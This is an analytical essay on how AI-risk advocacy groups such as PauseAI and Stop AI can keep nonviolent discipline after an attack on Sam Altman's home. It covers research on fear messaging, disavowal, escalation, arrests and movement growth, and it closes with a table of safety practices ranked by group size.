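Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing on extinction Weiss-Blatt criticised, is a harder case. He argued in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international agreement. Critics cite this as support for violence. Defenders answer that states enforce many laws and treaties by force, and that this gives private citizens no right to do so. The distinction between state and private force is sound, but readers can easily miss it in a short post, so anyone who argues for this kind of enforcement should state it every time.

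PauseAI's main reply is that peaceful groups give frightened people an alternative. It says that without them there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment and, at the margins, lead to extreme behaviour, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups.

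The April attack does not settle this. The accused had found a peaceful movement two years earlier, which is evidence against the idea that finding one is enough. But he attended none of its events, so he never had the friends or the work that are supposed to keep people from violence. An online channel full of alarming news may frighten people without giving them much of an alternative. PauseAI's argument would be stronger if new members of its server quickly heard from a local organiser and had something useful to do.

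### Evidence on frightening messages

No published study appears to have tested whether warnings of extinction from AI increase support for violence. The findings on Tamil Canadians described earlier concern fear caused by a war, not by a campaign's warnings. Research on other messages provides some clues.

Nathan Kalmoe's *Fueling the Fire* (2014) reports survey experiments in which some Americans read political messages with mild violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause, and others read versions without them. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. Kalmoe didn't test predictions of disaster, so the result gives organisers more reason to avoid "war on AI companies" than to avoid the word "extinction".

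Other psychologists have studied how reminders of death affect support for violence. In a 2006 study by Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues, Iranian students who had been thinking about their own death were more favourable towards a fellow student who supported suicide attacks, and politically conservative American students given similar reminders were more supportive of extreme military force. The samples were small, and a later project across many laboratories failed to reproduce a classic result from the same line of research. Thinking about your own death may also affect you differently from hearing that humanity is in danger.

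Frightening messages can lead to constructive action too. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 papers, largely about health, and found that appeals to fear generally changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. The appeals worked better when they included advice on what people could do about the danger. None of this research measured violence, but it supports PauseAI's habit of pairing its warnings with petitions, meetings and marches.

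Even a good experiment could not measure the risk of an actual attack. Suppose warnings reach ten million people and raise each person's chance of committing an attack from one in ten million to two in ten million. The warnings would cause one extra attack on average, which could kill someone, but no survey could detect the change. Researchers could still test how warnings affect support for violence by randomly assigning people to read a warning alone, a warning with a peaceful action, or neither.

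Organisers don't have to wait for that. They can say that AI might kill everyone, and how likely they think it is, without calling individual executives murderers. They can criticise a company's decisions without posting pictures of its staff. "This is our last chance" is a riskier slogan than "we need a treaty soon", because if that chance is missed, there is nothing lawful left to try. These changes weaken the message very little. Hiding a sincere belief in the danger would weaken it much more, and supporters might start looking for speakers who seemed more honest.

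People at AI companies can also change their language. After the attack, Altman called the fear of AI justified and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all AI critics together as "doomers", though he took a kinder view of Lehane's remarks after reading the full interview. Even so, if companies treat every critic as an accomplice, some frightened people will conclude that nobody intends to listen to them.

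### The first day after an attack

A group that learns of an attack by somebody who may have been in its channels should first save its records. When PauseAI heard about such an attack, it banned the suspect, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban. Others stopped the deletion when they realised that investigators might need the messages. To its credit, PauseAI disclosed this itself; a partial deletion discovered later would have looked like a cover-up. A better procedure would be to freeze the account, export its messages and the moderators' notes, and postpone any deletion until a lawyer agrees.

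The group should then contact the police without waiting for them to call. It can hand over the suspect's messages and say who dealt with them. It should ask a lawyer before giving anyone a full membership list or other people's private conversations. In its statement, PauseAI invited investigators to write to its press address, but a detective could more easily phone a named person, and an urgent request would be less likely to get lost among journalists' questions.

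The public statement can be short. It should condemn the attack, express concern for the victims, and set out the known links. PauseAI did all of this with unusual precision, citing the 34 messages, the warning and his two years on the server. Both groups also told Goldman that he was never a member, but this was far less informative, because membership means little in a movement that anyone can join with a click.

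Some of PauseAI's wording was more certain than necessary. An open movement with chapters in many countries can't easily guarantee that "he attended no events". "We have found no record that he attended an event" would remain true even if someone later produced a photograph of him at one. PauseAI also accused commentators of exploiting the attack to discredit AI safety. This complaint was fair where they had called him a PauseAI activist, but it drew attention from the victims to PauseAI's own grievance and could have waited a few days.

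Stop AI chose to disclose the exchange on its forum, which outsiders might never have discovered. Its post on 14 April, four days after the attack, also said that the group had "always adhered to nonviolent activism". That claim was unwise because the same post went on to mention the removal of its co-founders for provocative remarks about violence. The group could have said that its policy had always been nonviolent and that it had acted when people broke it.

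Elmore's problem was different, because PauseAI US does not run the global server. The shared name still led reporters to ask about it as soon as Elmore's plane landed in Washington. Groups with similar names can prepare for this by agreeing who answers for each online space. They should also avoid passing blame to one another while the facts are still coming in.

### Whether to continue with events

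Elmore was on the way to a demonstration at the Capitol and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI said some of the group's members were anxious about any association with the attack, but Sizemore wanted the group to keep organising. Maxime Fournes said PauseAI would continue its lawful work.

They were right not to cancel the whole programme. Doing so would have let one attacker halt a peaceful campaign, much as a rule of automatic suspension would have let one attacker halt Gandhi's. It would also have left anxious supporters at home with their phones when they most needed company. A lobbying day or an indoor meeting poses little danger to the people who have just been attacked.

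A protest outside the victim's workplace is different because the staff may not be able to tell a peaceful crowd from a threatening one, and an imitator could hide in it. The second alarm at Altman's home came two days after the first. Although nobody has established a connection between the two, the organisers of a march to OpenAI's office that week would have had good reason to postpone it or move it to a government building. They could ask the police about specific threats, explain the change publicly and announce a new date, so that the delay did not look like surrender. Organisers should never plan protests at anyone's home.

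### Whether disavowal works

Condemnation may affect the general public, the movement's supporters and people considering an attack, but the evidence for each effect is limited. Simpson and colleagues expected open dissociation to help moderates but did not test this. No published experiment appears to have measured how a group's disavowal of a lone attacker who had used its forum affects trust in the group.

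Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told Duffy that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible, and that the AI movement was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised its fringe. Even tactically, though, a lukewarm condemnation of an attack would be a mistake, because moderates can hardly gain credibility without clearly distancing themselves from the attacker, and research on radical flanks gives little reason to expect attempted murder to help a movement.

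Leaders seem able to influence their supporters' views on violence. Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason report in *Radical American Partisanship* (2022) that Americans who read a message against violence from Joe Biden or Donald Trump became less approving of political violence. Presidents have much more authority over their parties than PauseAI's chief executive has over strangers on Discord. Still, the result suggests that a group's statement about an attack should address supporters directly, in the channels where they talk, as well as reporters. Some people online were calling the attacker a hero within days, and moderators who leave such posts up weaken the group's statement to the press.

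The effect on a would-be attacker is the hardest to study. After other activists condemned the Bristol bombings, animal liberation activists did not repeat them, but there may have been other reasons. Researchers disagree about whether publicity for one attack encourages the next. Sherry Towers and colleagues (2015) found that mass killings with firearms in the United States became more likely for about 13 days after a similar attack. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek (2018), using data on mass killings from 2006 to 2013, found no significant sign of contagion and thought the clusters could be random.

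A group loses almost nothing by acting as if contagion were possible. In its statement about an attack, it can leave out the suspect's photograph, quotations from his writings and any description of his method, and it can tell readers whom to contact if they are worried about a friend or themselves. PauseAI did not name the suspect in its statement, but the only contact it gave worried readers was a press address.

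## How far the lessons fit AI risk advocacy

No published study appears to have measured nonviolent discipline in the AI risk movement, so its organisers have to draw lessons from uprisings against dictators, the American civil rights movement, and campaigns about the climate and animals. Some of those lessons apply to AI, but others depended on conditions that AI groups do not share.

### Aims, opponents and numbers

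AI risk groups want new laws and treaties, which in a democracy depend heavily on voters. So the experiments showing that violence makes a group unpopular are more relevant than the success rates of revolutions. Pinckney found that campaigns with reformist goals stayed peaceful more often, which is encouraging. But asking some of the world's richest companies to stop their main work is a drastic demand, and may make extreme tactics seem appropriate.

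Much of the movement's protest takes place outside AI companies' offices. A company cannot imprison anyone, but it depends on its staff, customers and investors. Uprisings benefited when soldiers and officials refused orders, and engineers are their nearest equivalent at an AI company. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, a forum post from about 2023, says that workers at Amazon, Google and other technology firms held a climate walkout in 25 cities. It credits them with Amazon's promise to reach zero carbon by 2040. Amazon made the promise the day before the walkout, but its workers had already said they would take part, so their pressure may well have contributed. Engineers who fear for their safety are unlikely to side with protesters, which makes the case against violence and threats stronger than it was in many earlier movements.

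*Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, predicts that as executives hire more guards, attackers may turn to researchers on open campuses and local politicians who approve data centres. The article does not test this theory on data, but somebody had already shot at the Indianapolis councilman's home. A group's ban on threats should therefore cover everyone connected with AI, including people who never appear in the news.

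Pinckney's link between repression and violence probably holds in democracies too, because crowd research there also found that heavy-handed policing makes violence seem more justified. The link may not be as strong, though. Organisers in democracies can turn to elections, courts and planning hearings when a protest fails, but this helps less if supporters come to believe that officials have stopped listening.

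The AI risk movement is too small to have the main strength of successful nonviolent campaigns, which was mass participation. A few hundred marchers can't bring a city to a halt. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 forum post, says that little more than 1,000 people had committed to a proposed march on Washington. Discipline is easier at this scale because organisers can know most of the participants, but each lapse does more damage. If one person breaks a window at a march of 300, newspapers may print only that person's picture.

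Online recruitment makes marshals and briefings less useful, because they never reach people who know the movement only through a chat server. Groups have to rely more on moderators and on local organisers who contact newcomers. A rule against proposing violence works as well online as in a meeting.

PauseAI's international reach makes the case for a quick way to suspend a chapter stronger. It also makes a rule of lawful action harder to apply, since a march that is legal in London may be a crime elsewhere. Local disruption is also less effective against an international problem. Six Nashville stores could desegregate their own lunch counters, but if a single AI company stopped work, its competitors could continue.

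### The belief that time is short

The largest difference is that many AI campaigners think everyone may die, and soon. Transformer notes that British abolitionists formed their committee in 1787, won a ban on the slave trade in 1807, and took about three more decades to achieve full abolition. People who expect superintelligence within a few years do not think they have that long.

The belief that little time is left weakens strategic arguments for restraint. Organisers can explain that violence loses a movement support over the following years, but that hardly matters to somebody who doesn't expect to live through them. A moral rule against violence applies however little time is left, so AI groups need such a rule more than most movements do.

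*Beyond Misuse* treats fear of extinction as an unusual grievance because the harm lies entirely in the future. According to the paper, the danger of violence arises when people believe both that the threat is credible and that no legitimate way of stopping it remains. Organisers who share the first belief can still challenge the second by showing supporters a hearing, bill or vote they can influence.

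Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites climate activism as reassurance, since campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without causing the attacks on oil executives one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is useful but imperfect. *Beyond Misuse* notes that the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental group, committed arson in the 1990s and 2000s. Responsibility for climate change is also spread across thousands of firms and billions of consumers, while a handful of well-known people run the leading AI companies.

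### The dispute over escalation

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that after most of the crowd had left, police handcuffed at least four protesters, including Stop AI's co-founder Guido Reichstadter, for blocking the lobby doors. Officers formed a wall in front of the entrance, and Stop AI's supporters kept holding signs and walking around the building.

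Four days later Elliot Callender began posting daily updates on a hunger strike at the same office. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the fast. Anthropic could meet one of them on its own by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on its products, and it had already told investors in its prospectus that this could happen. It cannot meet some of the others, such as the ratification of a treaty.

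Callender also promised to stop if the strike caused health damage beyond limits set in advance. Others have already imitated the strike on a small scale. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four-day fast, and Davis reports that several people skipped a Thanksgiving meal in solidarity.

The 2025 hunger strikes are the best available guide to what this one may achieve. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. According to UnHerd, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind responded, despite the press coverage.

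On 2 December Pho described a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures, and asked whether the movement was ready for human barricades. Transformer had predicted a year earlier that the movement was most likely to split over peaceful lawbreaking.

Supporters of civil disobedience can argue that if campaigners say everyone may die but only sign petitions, the public may doubt that they mean it, and that accepting arrest shows they do. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company and that activists have to keep coming back and be "actually annoying". Civil disobedience also gives frightened people something serious to do that hurts nobody. Without it, a person who has lost faith in petitions may see no step between giving up and violence.

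There is some evidence that disruption works. Experiments found that nonviolent disruption did the most to win over people who had resisted a policy. Insulate Britain, a climate group that blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, was unpopular and said it had failed. But Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, credits it with making insulation a much more prominent issue, and Transformer reports that moderate groups then won real policy changes.

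If Insulate Britain succeeded, it did so by drawing attention to a neglected subject. AI already gets plenty of attention, and much of the public wants it regulated. Transformer cites an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 72 per cent of British respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Groups that stick to lawful action can argue that they need to turn this support into votes and legislation, and that arrests would distract from that work.

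A contributor to *Why aren’t we engaging in direct action*, an online discussion, raised a second objection, the unilateralist's curse. When many people separately consider the same risky action, whoever is most optimistic about it goes ahead, even if most others think it harmful. Suppose 20 small groups consider a blockade that would do more harm than good. If each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 88 per cent. The contributor worried in particular that a blockade would polarise the debate and make OpenAI's engineers hostile to safety work.

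Lawful action also has a practical advantage, because a large group can explain "obey the law" to thousands of strangers much more quickly than it can teach them the limits of a sit-in.

Lawful action is the better rule for any group that anyone can join. Civil disobedience is defensible when a separate, small and trained group does it openly, leaves exits clear and accepts the legal penalty. The group should also choose a target that makes its complaint clear. The Nashville students broke the rule they objected to, so anyone who saw a photograph of the sit-in could understand the complaint. A photograph of a blocked lobby door would not show what the protesters object to. A sit-in at the office of a legislator who refuses to hold a hearing would make the complaint clearer, and it would spare company employees. It is unknown whether either protest would improve the chances of an AI treaty.

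### Arrests and "anti-tech extremism"

*The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) counted at least 37 arrests in the United States by early August, and 12 more cases in which police stepped in to keep people from confronting local leaders. One of those arrested was Pablo Payan, a maintenance manager from Indiana. At a public meeting in Hobart about an Amazon data centre, he refused to identify himself before speaking, and officers began to remove him. Payan says they arrested him when he asked why.

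Police intelligence units have also been watching lawful protests. *Anti-Tech Extremism Worries the Same Federal Government That's Been Fueling Anti-Tech Extremism* (Brown, 2026) quotes WIRED's finding that a Northern Virginia centre monitored constitutionally protected events, including protests against Tesla. Android Authority reports that at least one centre listed photographing a data centre as suspicious.

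National politicians have gone further. In September 2026 President Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that he said pleased only China, according to *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (Hampton, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton had asked the Justice Department in June to investigate foreign influence behind the opposition. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who had blamed China for protests against his planned data centre in Utah, later admitted he had "no evidence". A Gallup survey that year found that 71 per cent of Americans, including 63 per cent of Republicans, opposed a data centre in their area, so foreign influence is hardly needed to explain the opposition. In its warning about foreign agents, which is backed by a maximum sentence of five years in prison, the Justice Department also said that it protects people's right to express their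 opinions.

Pinckney found that discipline falls when repression continues. This is the finding to watch for AI risk advocacy, along with the danger of authorities treating peaceful and violent people alike. The United States is still far from treating them alike. Police arrested Payan for trespass and disorderly conduct, whereas one federal charge over the attack on Altman's home carries at least five years in prison. No one knows how many data centre protests passed without an arrest, so the figure of 37 cannot be turned into a rate.

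*Beyond Misuse* warns that treating opposition to AI as a security threat is likely to speed up radicalisation, because people with real grievances will take it to mean that legitimate channels are closed. Organisers can't control what officials say, but they can explain a hearing's rules to supporters beforehand, find lawyers and publicise unfair arrests. If police remove someone for asking a question, that person may win sympathy, as long as nobody else in the room becomes violent.

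### Partial victories

On 23 November 2026, the day Callender's updates began, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Al Jazeera reported that he wanted independent oversight to support the framework. Much of the movement has asked for something close to this, though the call is not binding.

Pinckney's puzzling finding that discipline fell after concessions applies only loosely, because it concerned governments that gave something to a campaign, and there is no evidence that AI protests caused the UN call. The more likely problem is a quarrel between people who want to work on the framework and people who regard it as a distraction. Groups can reduce that risk by agreeing now which terms they would accept and which they would keep protesting against.

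The deadline creates another difficulty, because if November 2027 arrives without a framework, every supporter will see the failure on the same day. Research on failed protests suggests that many would drift away and some would want more radical tactics. Organisers could set smaller goals before then, such as a government's promise to attend negotiations, and have a peaceful action ready in case the deadline is missed.

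### People angry about jobs and local harms

In a poll cited by Transformer, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that large protests would have to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Hundreds of people have since marched in London and Stockholm, so McCoy may have underestimated the appeal of existential risk as a cause, but a movement of tens of thousands would probably need to take up the other causes too.

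Anton Leicht, a policy commentator, fears that a coalition serving everyone's concerns would leave extinction out of any law it won. A broad coalition could also weaken discipline, because newcomers may not share the existing groups' attitude to violence. Transformer found that AI safety advocates quickly condemned the attack on Altman's home, while many people outside their circles joked about it online, and one asked how to support the suspect's bail fund.

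Longer-standing advocates have also used dangerous language. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman, whose main concern is human extinction, said he regretted the wording.

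The earlier research suggests that organisers should worry more about rapid growth than about mixed motives. Diverse crowds were no more violent in Pinckney's data, and Swedish radicals were more peaceful when they planned protests with moderates. Movements that grew very rapidly, however, could not train people fast enough. *You should come to the AI protest* told readers to expect marchers who cared about water use or child safety, but kept the demand to a conditional pause. A coalition can likewise unite people who come for different reasons behind one demand and one rule of conduct.

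Local campaigns may help to keep the movement peaceful. In the simulation of repeated failure, visible progress kept people from radicalising, and a council can refuse a data centre within months, whereas a treaty may take years. Local organisers also know people whom national groups will never meet. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* notes that an attacker could be a resident angry about a planning decision, with no links to any organisation the authorities watch. A neighbour at a residents' meeting is more likely to notice that person's distress than a moderator in another country.

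### What growth does to the number of incidents

Suppose that violence occurs at one in 2,000 AI protests, which is close to the rates of injury and property damage at the American protests of April and May 2025. A movement that holds 100 events then has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one violent incident. If it holds 5,000 equally safe events, the chance rises to about 92 per cent, with 2.5 incidents expected on average. A movement of that size should assume that violence will happen and prepare its response.

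The true rate for AI protests could be very different. The 2025 events were part of broad opposition to a president, while AI protests often take place outside company offices and sometimes include blockades. The rate may rise if new groups form faster than they can train marshals. Incidents may also cluster, because one clash can provoke another in the same week.

AI groups' record is too short to show how often their events are likely to turn violent. If something has never happened in a number of independent trials, dividing three by that number gives a rough upper limit on its rate, with 95 per cent confidence. A group that has held 100 events without violence could still have a true rate as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, 5,000 events would bring 150 incidents, compared with 2.5 at a rate of 0.05 per cent.

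Counting events also leaves out lone attackers. The attack on Altman's home, for example, came before dawn, with no demonstration nearby. The risk of such attacks depends on how many people a movement's message reaches and how they react to it, so it can grow while the number of protests stays the same.

### Priorities at three sizes

A group of 50 needs few formal procedures, because its members know one another. It should write down its rule of nonviolence, name someone members can call if a friend's behavior worries them, and choose safe places to protest. It can ask a few experienced members to act as marshals.

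When a group has 1,000 members, its organisers don't know most of the people at an event. Trained marshals, clear authority to end the event, and planning with any other group that shares the march then become much more important.

Most supporters of a movement of 50,000 are online, where the main dangers are that a threat goes unnoticed or that someone loosely connected to the group carries out an attack. At this size, safety contacts and moderators are a higher priority than marshals. The central organisers can let local groups choose sites, but they should not make the whole system depend on a head office. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* noted that PauseAI had funds only until October and that its local chapters mostly ran themselves.

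Current groups visibly train people to persuade. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of a PauseAI gathering, describes sign-making, talks by local organisers, lobbying training, meetings and a protest. Such a programme could easily include an evening of rehearsing what to do when someone throws a bottle.

In the table, 1 marks the practice to start with at each size. The order is a judgement, since no study has compared these practices.

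| Practice | Evidence | Fit to AI advocacy | Cost | Do groups visibly do it? | 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule naming forbidden acts | Weak for pledges; some case evidence for clear messages | Strong | Very low | Yes, with gaps on property and jokes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety contact who reports threats | Good that attackers tell others; prevention untested | Strong | Low | No contact advertised | 2 | 4 | 2 |
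| Safe site and someone who can end the event | Moderate, from case comparisons | Strong | Low | Partly | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Graded sanctions | Indirect | Good for members, poor for strangers | Low | Warnings and expulsions, but no published scale | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Useful work and reachable goals for newcomers | Indirect, from psychology and a simulation | Strong | High in organisers' time | Yes, mainly lobbying and local events | 5 | 7 | 6 |
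| Plan for the first day after an attack | Weak | Strong | Low | Statements in April 2026; no published plan | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Joint planning with partner groups | Moderate, from Swedish protests | Good | Moderate | Some joint marches | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Trained marshals | Weak; long use but no controlled comparison | Good at marches, none for lone attackers | Moderate | Little published training | 8 | 3 | 5 |
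| Moderated public channels | Indirect | Strong | High at large scale | Yes, at PauseAI and Stop AI | 9 | 6 | 3 |
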